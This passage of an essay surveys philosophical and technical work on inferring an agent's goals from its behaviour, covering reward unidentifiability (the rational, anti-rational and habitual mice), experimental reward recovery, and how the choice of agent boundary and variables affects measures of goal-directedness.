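Their example is abstract, but the following case has the same structure. A sailor in distress has time for two radio calls and can't hear any reply. The coastguard is listening on channel 1 with probability 0.9 and on channel 2 otherwise. She makes her first call on channel 1 and should make her second on channel 2, because if the coastguard is on channel 1, they have already heard her. Calling on both channels is certain to work, while calling twice on channel 1 would work only nine times in ten.

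Suppose we begin watching after the first call. She has learned nothing from it, so by Bayes' rule she should still give channel 1 a probability of 0.9. But someone who started with that belief and wanted the coastguard to hear her at least once from then on would call on channel 1. To explain the second call by the same goal, we have to say that she believes the coastguard is on channel 2, as she would if she knew that the first call had failed.

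McGregor and colleagues prove that this always works for agents without limits on their policies. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the rest of the policy stays optimal as long as we update on the system's observations and actions, and also on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this way of updating *value-laden filtering*. The agent should ignore the cases where it has already succeeded, because nothing it does now matters in them.

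We can also keep the ordinary updating and change the goal so that a second success doesn't count. The sailor then thinks the coastguard is probably on channel 1, but that she has nothing more to gain there. So her second call fits two different beliefs. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always make this switch. Neither kind of updating is guaranteed for an agent with too little memory, such as the driver.

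Earlier work in the same programme looked inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, treat each internal state as standing for a belief about the outside world, and require that when an observation moves the system to a new state, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a goal and require the system's actions to be the best ones for that goal, given those beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) These conditions rule out some interpretations, but McGregor and colleagues note that the belief conditions are fairly weak and that an interpretation, where one exists, isn't unique. Looking inside a system therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity unless we know what its internal states stand for.

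### Three mice

The goals that fit an agent's behaviour also depend on how good we assume it is at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's skills, blind spots and biases. A planner and a reward function fit an agent if together they produce its policy.

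*Any* reward function fits any policy, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann also pick out three simple pairs. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, they are:

| Mouse | Reward for running to the cheese | Reward for running away | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
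| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Runs to the cheese whatever the rewards are |

The anti-rational mouse has no false beliefs. It knows where the cheese is and what will happen if it runs there, but it reliably does what it likes least.

We can fill in the same three rows for every choice the mouse would make in any maze, so more observations can't distinguish between the rows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the whole policy.

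Even the rational row can describe the mouse's goals implausibly. Suppose the mouse freezes whenever a bell rings, even though the cheese is right beside it. Most people would say the bell frightens the mouse out of getting what it wants. In the rational row, however, the mouse gets a reward for freezing when it hears the bell, and it never makes a mistake.

If we only want to predict the mouse, it doesn't matter which description we use. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, illustrates this with a rival to general relativity that makes all the same predictions. But people also want to know each other's preferences so they can act on them. Someone who wants to please the mouse should give it cheese if it is rational and take the cheese away if it is anti-rational. If it is habitual, she can do nothing to please it.

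Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper could do as a result. Whatever she does, her loss will be at least half that of the worst possible policy under some reward function that fits the behaviour. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to give the mouse cheese, her loss is half the worst possible, whichever mouse it is. If she favours either option, her loss is larger for one of the mice.

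### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose among the goals that fit an agent's behaviour. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both.

Any pair that fits the mouse must be at least about as complex as the mouse's policy, because a short program can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward. But another short program can build any of the three rows from the policy. For the rational row, it only has to define a reward of 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. So all three rows are nearly as simple as a pair that fits the mouse can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also turns a sensible account of the mouse into its opposite, and makes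 the program hardly any longer.

This argument depends on using a programming language in which such operations are short. Somebody could design a language in which the true account of human preferences was the single character "0" and everything else took millions of characters, but they would already have to know that account to do so.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the three rows, so choosing the simplest account would favour the wrong ones. A sensible account has to specify which of someone's choices are mistakes, and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Researchers have found that Americans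 and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the line between wants and errors depends partly on who draws it, an account that includes the line contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

This is plausible for people but less so for mice. The shortest program for a mouse's policy may well be one that finds the cheese and plans a route to it. In that case, the sensible account is about as simple as the others, and the habitual row contains the same program, labelled as a habit. Choosing the simplest program then gives us the right one, but we still need a way to decide which parts of it to call wants.

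Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't penalise the habitual row, which runs as fast as the policy does. Penalising only complex rewards favours the habitual row, since its reward is always zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the other two. A requirement that the planner and the reward be equally complex would be easy to get round by treating half of the mouse's choices as habits and rewarding it for the other half.

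### Fewer goals and better planners

We can also restrict which goals we consider. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four, one for each balloon, and we can restrict MEG to utilities that depend on the cheese. This rules out utilities that reward the behaviour itself. It doesn't separate a goal from its opposite unless we exclude the opposite too. If the true goal isn't on the list, we can at best find a listed goal that resembles it.

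We can also restrict the planner. If we assume that the mouse is rational, we can rule out the anti-rational and habitual rows. This assumption is too strong for people, so many researchers assume, as in MEG, that people are only *noisily* rational. This allows for occasional mistakes but not for the same mistake every time. If a chess player always loses his queen to the same trap and we allow only for noise, we will soon infer that he wants to lose it.

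More realistic planners allow for particular biases, but someone has to specify which patterns of behaviour are biases. Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulation, where this choice is especially important. If a man buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, he may be rational and want the product, or the advert may have overridden his judgement without changing what he wants. Both accounts predict the purchase, but the advert harmed him only if the second is true.

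### Choosing the maze

If we do assume that an agent is rational, we can learn a great deal from experiments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a grid maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y when that doesn't make the journey longer. We can't distinguish these possibilities from one maze. In a different maze, the agent may prefer y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows both that it values y and roughly how much.

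They prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead to any square can recover the agent's rewards as precisely as she likes:

1. She pairs off the squares and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. She keeps the winners, pairs them off again, and carries on until one is left. This is the best square, and she finds the worst in the same way.
2. For each remaining square, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. She adjusts the odds, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is almost indifferent.

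If the best square has value 1 and the worst 0, an agent values a square at 0.3 when it is indifferent between that square and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst. With 16 squares, an experimenter needs four experiments to find the best, four to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within 0.01. She needs so few because she sees what the agent would do from every square, which lets her make many comparisons at once. In general, the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the number of squares to the error.

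Even apart from the harmless choice of scale and zero point for the rewards, Amin and Singh can't rule out that every square has the same reward. An agent that didn't care where it went might do anything, including everything a cheese-lover would do. Amin and Singh don't require their method to get this case right.

The result needs strong assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly in every environment, and so must understand each one. Its rewards must depend on the squares it reaches, and must stay the same when the experimenter changes how actions lead to them. This excludes the goal of going left for its own sake. If we swap the controls, so that trying to go left takes the mouse right, a mouse that wants the left-hand square will change what it does. If it doesn't change, either it doesn't care which square it reaches or it isn't rational, and the method can't distinguish between the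 two. If we used the method on the anti-rational mouse, it would appear to work, but we would infer the opposite of each of the mouse's preferences.

An experimenter who can only build walls has less power. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 on some square. When they chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with about 0.97 for randomly chosen mazes. So a modest number of well-chosen experiments can be enough to estimate the rewards closely, at least for simulated agents that are rational. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce the ambiguity, with the aim of inferring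 rewards that carry over to new tasks.

Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built from language models meet Amin and Singh's assumptions. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that what we can infer about an agent's goals is strictly limited when its model of the world differs from the world. For example, an experimenter who thinks she is offering a mouse a choice between cheese and a bare wall will misread its choice if the mouse sees the cheese in a mirror.

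### Accepting what is left

Dennett accepts some of this ambiguity, but much less than the trivial construction allows. Someone taking the intentional stance starts by assuming that the system is rational, so they would never describe the mouse as anti-rational. They would also have no more reason to say that a system is rewarded for doing whatever it does than to say that a lectern wants to stay put. That still leaves cases like Brown's and Jones's rival accounts of Ella, where Dennett sees no deeper fact that either man could be missing.

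McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength of their framework that many teleo-environments fit the same system, because an observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance and how to take it. They leave open whether a system must meet some further condition to be a true agent. They admit that they cannot say which attributions are better or more natural, but they suspect it will rarely, if ever, be useful to say that an agent believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They think the limits on what real agents can remember and compute may provide a way to judge between attributions.

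This attitude makes sense for someone who wants to list the possible interpretations, but someone trying to help another person has to pick one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people do this all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. These assumptions may work well for friends and neighbours, but we have much less reason to trust them when interpreting a firm, a robot or an ant colony.

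If goals are inner states, we might identify them better by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to charm him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her call fits both explanations. Suppose we could read the program in her head. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below one half. Knowing which program she runs would tell us what she wants, provided that the quantity labelled "cards" really is about the cards.

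## Who chooses the variables, the boundary and the level of detail

To read the program in Alice's head, we would have to know which parts of the world are Alice and which of her internal variables represents the cards. Formal accounts of goals start after someone has answered these questions. For example, the graph of the mouse and the cheese relied on the assumption that the mouse's legs were part of the mouse and the floor wasn't.

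*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why physical agents don't come with a graph like this. It compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, a robot who is part of the world she acts in. Alexei learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller, so we can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy is made of the same sort of matter as everything around her, and nothing in that matter marks some events as her inputs and others as her outputs. If a second robot has the same program and the same experiences as Emmy, it will do whatever she does. Whether she controls one robot or both depends on where we draw the boundary around her.

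Emmy also has to choose a boundary between herself and her environment. Suppose she can take a $10 note or a $5 note, and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $10. If she calculates the value of taking the $5 in the usual way, by updating her beliefs as if she had taken it, she has to divide by a probability of zero. People avoid this by thinking only about what would happen outside them, but Demski and Garrabrant say we don't yet understand how they do it.

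An outside observer has an easier time because she can imagine replacing the agent with a different one. MEG and the formal definitions of intention both compare policies in this way. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that she can do this only after dividing the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, "which is most of the work".

### The man with the notebook

A man forgets everything overnight. Each evening, a baker posts a notice saying whether his van will be on the left or the right of the square the next morning, with both sides equally likely. The man copies the notice into a notebook. In the morning he reads the entry and walks to the side it gives. A prankster changes one entry in five, so the man finds the van four days out of five.

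The man takes the same walks whether we count the notebook as part of him or as part of his surroundings, but his MEG score for getting bread changes. If the notebook is part of him, he observes the notice and chooses a side. He scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, and his failures are lapses of memory. If the notebook is part of his surroundings, he observes the entry and always goes where it says. That gives him the best chance of bread, so he scores 0.69, the maximum.

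Suppose the prankster changes half the entries at random. If the boundary includes the notebook, the man scores zero for bread, seems to wander, and has no detectable goal. If the notebook is outside the boundary, he still scores zero for bread but scores 0.69 for standing at the place written in it, which makes following the notebook his goal. Most people would say that he wants bread and that somebody has tampered with his memory.

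Where we draw the line can also determine whether we find an agent at all. Suppose there is no prankster, but the baker starts posting every notice the wrong way round. The man records each breadless morning in his notebook, and after a few he adds an instruction to go to the opposite side. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the man and the notebook together are an agent, because they changed their policy when it stopped working. The man alone could not have adapted, because he would have forgotten each failure by the next day.

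*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies where to draw the boundary between agent and environment in reinforcement learning. A program that learns to play a video game often works from a shrunken picture of the screen. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as the program's first step. Suppose two screens are equally likely, one worth 1 point and the other worth 0, and they look identical after shrinking. If the program does the shrinking, it faces two situations, worth 1 and 0, but if the environment does it, the program faces only one, worth half a point on average. Moving the boundary can also change the best possible policy, but it doesn't change the average score of any given policy.

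This explains the man's two scores. With the first prankster, he gets bread four days out of five wherever we draw the line, but the best he could have done is every day if the notebook is part of him and four days out of five if it isn't. How often his walks lead to bread therefore doesn't depend on the line, but it is only an effect of what he does, and effects alone don't determine his goal.

### Whether the world draws the line

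Living cells are the best case for a boundary that needs no observer. The criterion, as *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) describes it, is that reactions inside the cell produce its membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions those reactions need. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that agents in general must also have boundaries that don't depend on an outside agent, because that outside agent would need another agent to separate it from its own surroundings, and so on without end.

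The regress would be a serious problem if drawing a boundary around something *made* it an agent. It isn't a problem for the weaker claim that we need a boundary to measure agency, since we can measure a table without anyone having measured us first.

The man also produces and maintains a boundary, his skin, whereas a missile doesn't build its own casing. But the man's skin leaves out the notebook, which he needs to adapt to the baker's mistake. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends the idea of a self-produced boundary from membranes to any constraint that a system depends on and regenerates. A firm might then qualify, because it replaces its staff as they leave. But constraints decay and recover at different speeds, so what counts as part of the system may depend on how long we watch it.

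Karl Friston and others have looked for the boundary in statistics instead. The *Markov blanket* of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know their values, we can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the graph. They propose that an agent's senses and actions form a blanket between its inner states and the world.

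Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that every variable in a graph has a Markov blanket, so we can find the agent's blanket only after deciding which variables are inside it. In their example, a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer. Both the hammer and a command from the patient's brain can activate the nerves in the spine that make the leg kick. If we start from the brain's command, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, so it becomes part of the patient's boundary. If we start from the spinal nerves, anyone who pushes the leg becomes part of the boundary. A more detailed graph that included the stretched tendon between the hammer and the nerves would have different blankets.

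A commenter on Demski's forum post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* argues that if we knew which variables made up the blanket, we would presumably already know where the agent was. Demski later withdrew the post's main claim, and the commenter still thinks that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets. That view is compatible with the commenter's objection, because a blanket may describe a boundary accurately without helping us to find it. Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* argues that the boundaries of living agents are neither unique nor fixed, which seems right for a man who is much more capable when he has his notebook.

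### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem affects every part of agency and not only the boundary. They take from earlier work four properties that an agent must have, and argue that we can't test for any of them without first making a choice:

- An agent is an individual, separate from its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing with it.
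- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. The best formal test for this is Kenton and colleagues', which they themselves say is relative to a choice of variables.
- An agent has goals. Since some goal fits any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
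- An agent adapts to what it observes. A working thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. We can call that adapting, or we can say that the thermostat follows one fixed rule and never adapts.

They call a set of these four choices a *reference frame*, and conclude that nothing is an agent except relative to one.

The term comes from physics, where dependence on a frame doesn't make a quantity subjective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, his velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Anyone who knows one figure and the speed of the train can work out the other. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables and the boundary, calculation alone gives the notebook man's score of 0.19 or 0.69.

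But Abel and colleagues' frames differ from a physicist's in two ways that weaken the comparison. Theirs include a principle for deciding whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal, while a physicist's frame doesn't include a rule for what counts as moving. If two people disagree about whether a thermostat has goals, we can always assign them different frames, but this just restates their disagreement. Physicists can also convert any velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting goals. Even if we know that the man scores 0.19 with his notebook inside the boundary, we can't work out his score with it outside unless we also know how he uses it.

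Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined frames rigorously or proved their claim. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, as Dennett does. If that works, the choice isn't arbitrary. Their argument still shows that a claim about agency is incomplete until we state our assumptions. For example, the dispute over whether a thermostat is adaptive largely disappears once both sides say what they mean by adapting.

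### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard ask how precisely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later or prevent another mouse from having it. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal and ask whether that was part of the goal too. Saying exactly which conditions we mean is impractical outside toy examples.

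Experiments can answer some of these questions. If all the cheese in the maze is cheddar, "get cheddar" and "get cheese" have the same MEG score. If we put cheddar on one side and brie on the other, a mouse that wants cheddar will choose the cheddar, while one that wants any cheese has no reason to prefer either side. It is harder to tell what a mouse wants if it ignores cheese once it is full. It may have wanted the cheese to end its hunger, or hunger may be what makes it want cheese.

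A goal may also have no single correct level of detail. If a mouse has only ever encountered one brand of cheese and couldn't tell it from another, there is presumably no fact about whether it wants that brand or just cheese, so a measure should give both descriptions the same score.

A more detailed model may be more accurate and still have no variable for the goal we are looking for. A description at the level of atoms, for example, has no variable for cheese. Demski and Garrabrant note that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, which is why we can go on valuing the same things when physicists change their minds about what matter is.

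### Two mice

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice look for the same cheese. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they decide at the same moment. An arrow therefore runs from each mouse's decision to the other's, which creates a loop in the graph. Because of the loop, we can no longer get the probability of a course of events by multiplying the rules together, as we did for one mouse.

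Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine that one mouse sees a second move away from the cheese. The second mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the first can't tell which without knowing the second's policy. We could use game theory to look for a pair of policies that are each the best response to the other. But we would have to assume whether the mice were competing or cooperating, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We could instead model what each mouse believes about the other, including what it believes the other believes about it. There is no obvious level at which to stop, though people seldom go beyond two or three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

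The loop is fairly easy to remove. We can divide time into small steps and let each mouse respond to what the other did a step earlier, a method Bruineberg and colleagues mention for removing loops between an organism and its surroundings. We can then score one mouse while treating the other's policy as part of the environment. The bluff is a more serious problem. Moving away from the cheese may be the first mouse's best way to get it if the second mouse tends to follow, but it is a mistake if the second mouse takes no notice. So the goal we find for one mouse depends on what we assume about the other, and we have to decide which of the other's responses to hold fixed.

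A quantity can be objective even if it is very hard to compute, as the best move in a chess position often is. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, since they say failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent, though it may be evidence of a poor model.

Their main thesis is that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that Dennett's view allows several equally valid interpretations of a system, so a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems true of MEG, but Dennett's reply applies here too, since how well a model fits is an objective fact. Their argument therefore counts against a measure that works without any choice of model, but it doesn't show that the person measuring decides the result.

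They propose that researchers stop trying to detect goals and instead watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in multi-agent simulations. This could teach us a lot, but someone still has to decide what to simulate and what to record. They also accept that existing measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases.

### Variables that survive intervention

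The best reply to all this is that some variables predict the effects of interventions better than others, and that this is a fact about the world. Total cholesterol, an example discussed in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, is a poor choice of cause because it is the sum of kinds of cholesterol that affect disease differently. If we know only that an experimenter raised the total, we can't predict the effect on disease, even with perfect data, because we don't know which kind she raised.

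We can test the variables in a description of a goal in the same way. Suppose a mouse eats cheese but ignores nuts. The instruction "put food on the left" is ambiguous because the mouse's response depends on which food we use, but "put cheese on the left" is not if the mouse treats all cheeses alike, and dividing cheese into brands adds nothing useful. So we should add detail to the description until swapping one thing that fits it for another no longer changes what the mouse does. This answers many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions without relying on anyone's taste, although we still have to choose which substitutions to try and which differences are small enough to ignore.

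In James Woodward's theory, causal explanations show what would happen under intervention. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this theory can't pick out the right level of explanation. Because it doesn't effectively limit which variables we may use, she argues, it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or supports explanations that are too high-level.

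Both problems arise for the mouse. If we want only the most accurate predictions, we should describe its neurons and leave out the cheese. If we instead want the simplest variable that predicts its moves, we can define one that equals 1 exactly when the mouse goes left, but this is as uninformative as saying the mouse is rewarded for whatever it does. To avoid such variables, we have to say which variables are natural, and we can't learn that from interventions alone.

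Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables and later dropped this condition from his most general definition. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends relativity to variables. If that is right, goals defined by causal influence should also depend on the choice of variables, and this would be no more reason to call goals unreal than to call causes unreal.

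The reply helps least with the boundary. Experiments can show that we need a variable for the notebook's entry, because we predict the man's walks perfectly with it and only 80% of them without it. But once the model includes the notice, the entry and the walk, we make the same predictions whether we call the entry part of the man or part of his surroundings.

Whether we describe the notebook as part of the man's memory or describe following it as his goal affects how someone could help him. A neighbour who wants to help him get what he wants may find a false entry. If the notebook is part of his memory, she should correct the entry. If his goal is to go to whatever place is written in the notebook, he will succeed whatever she writes.
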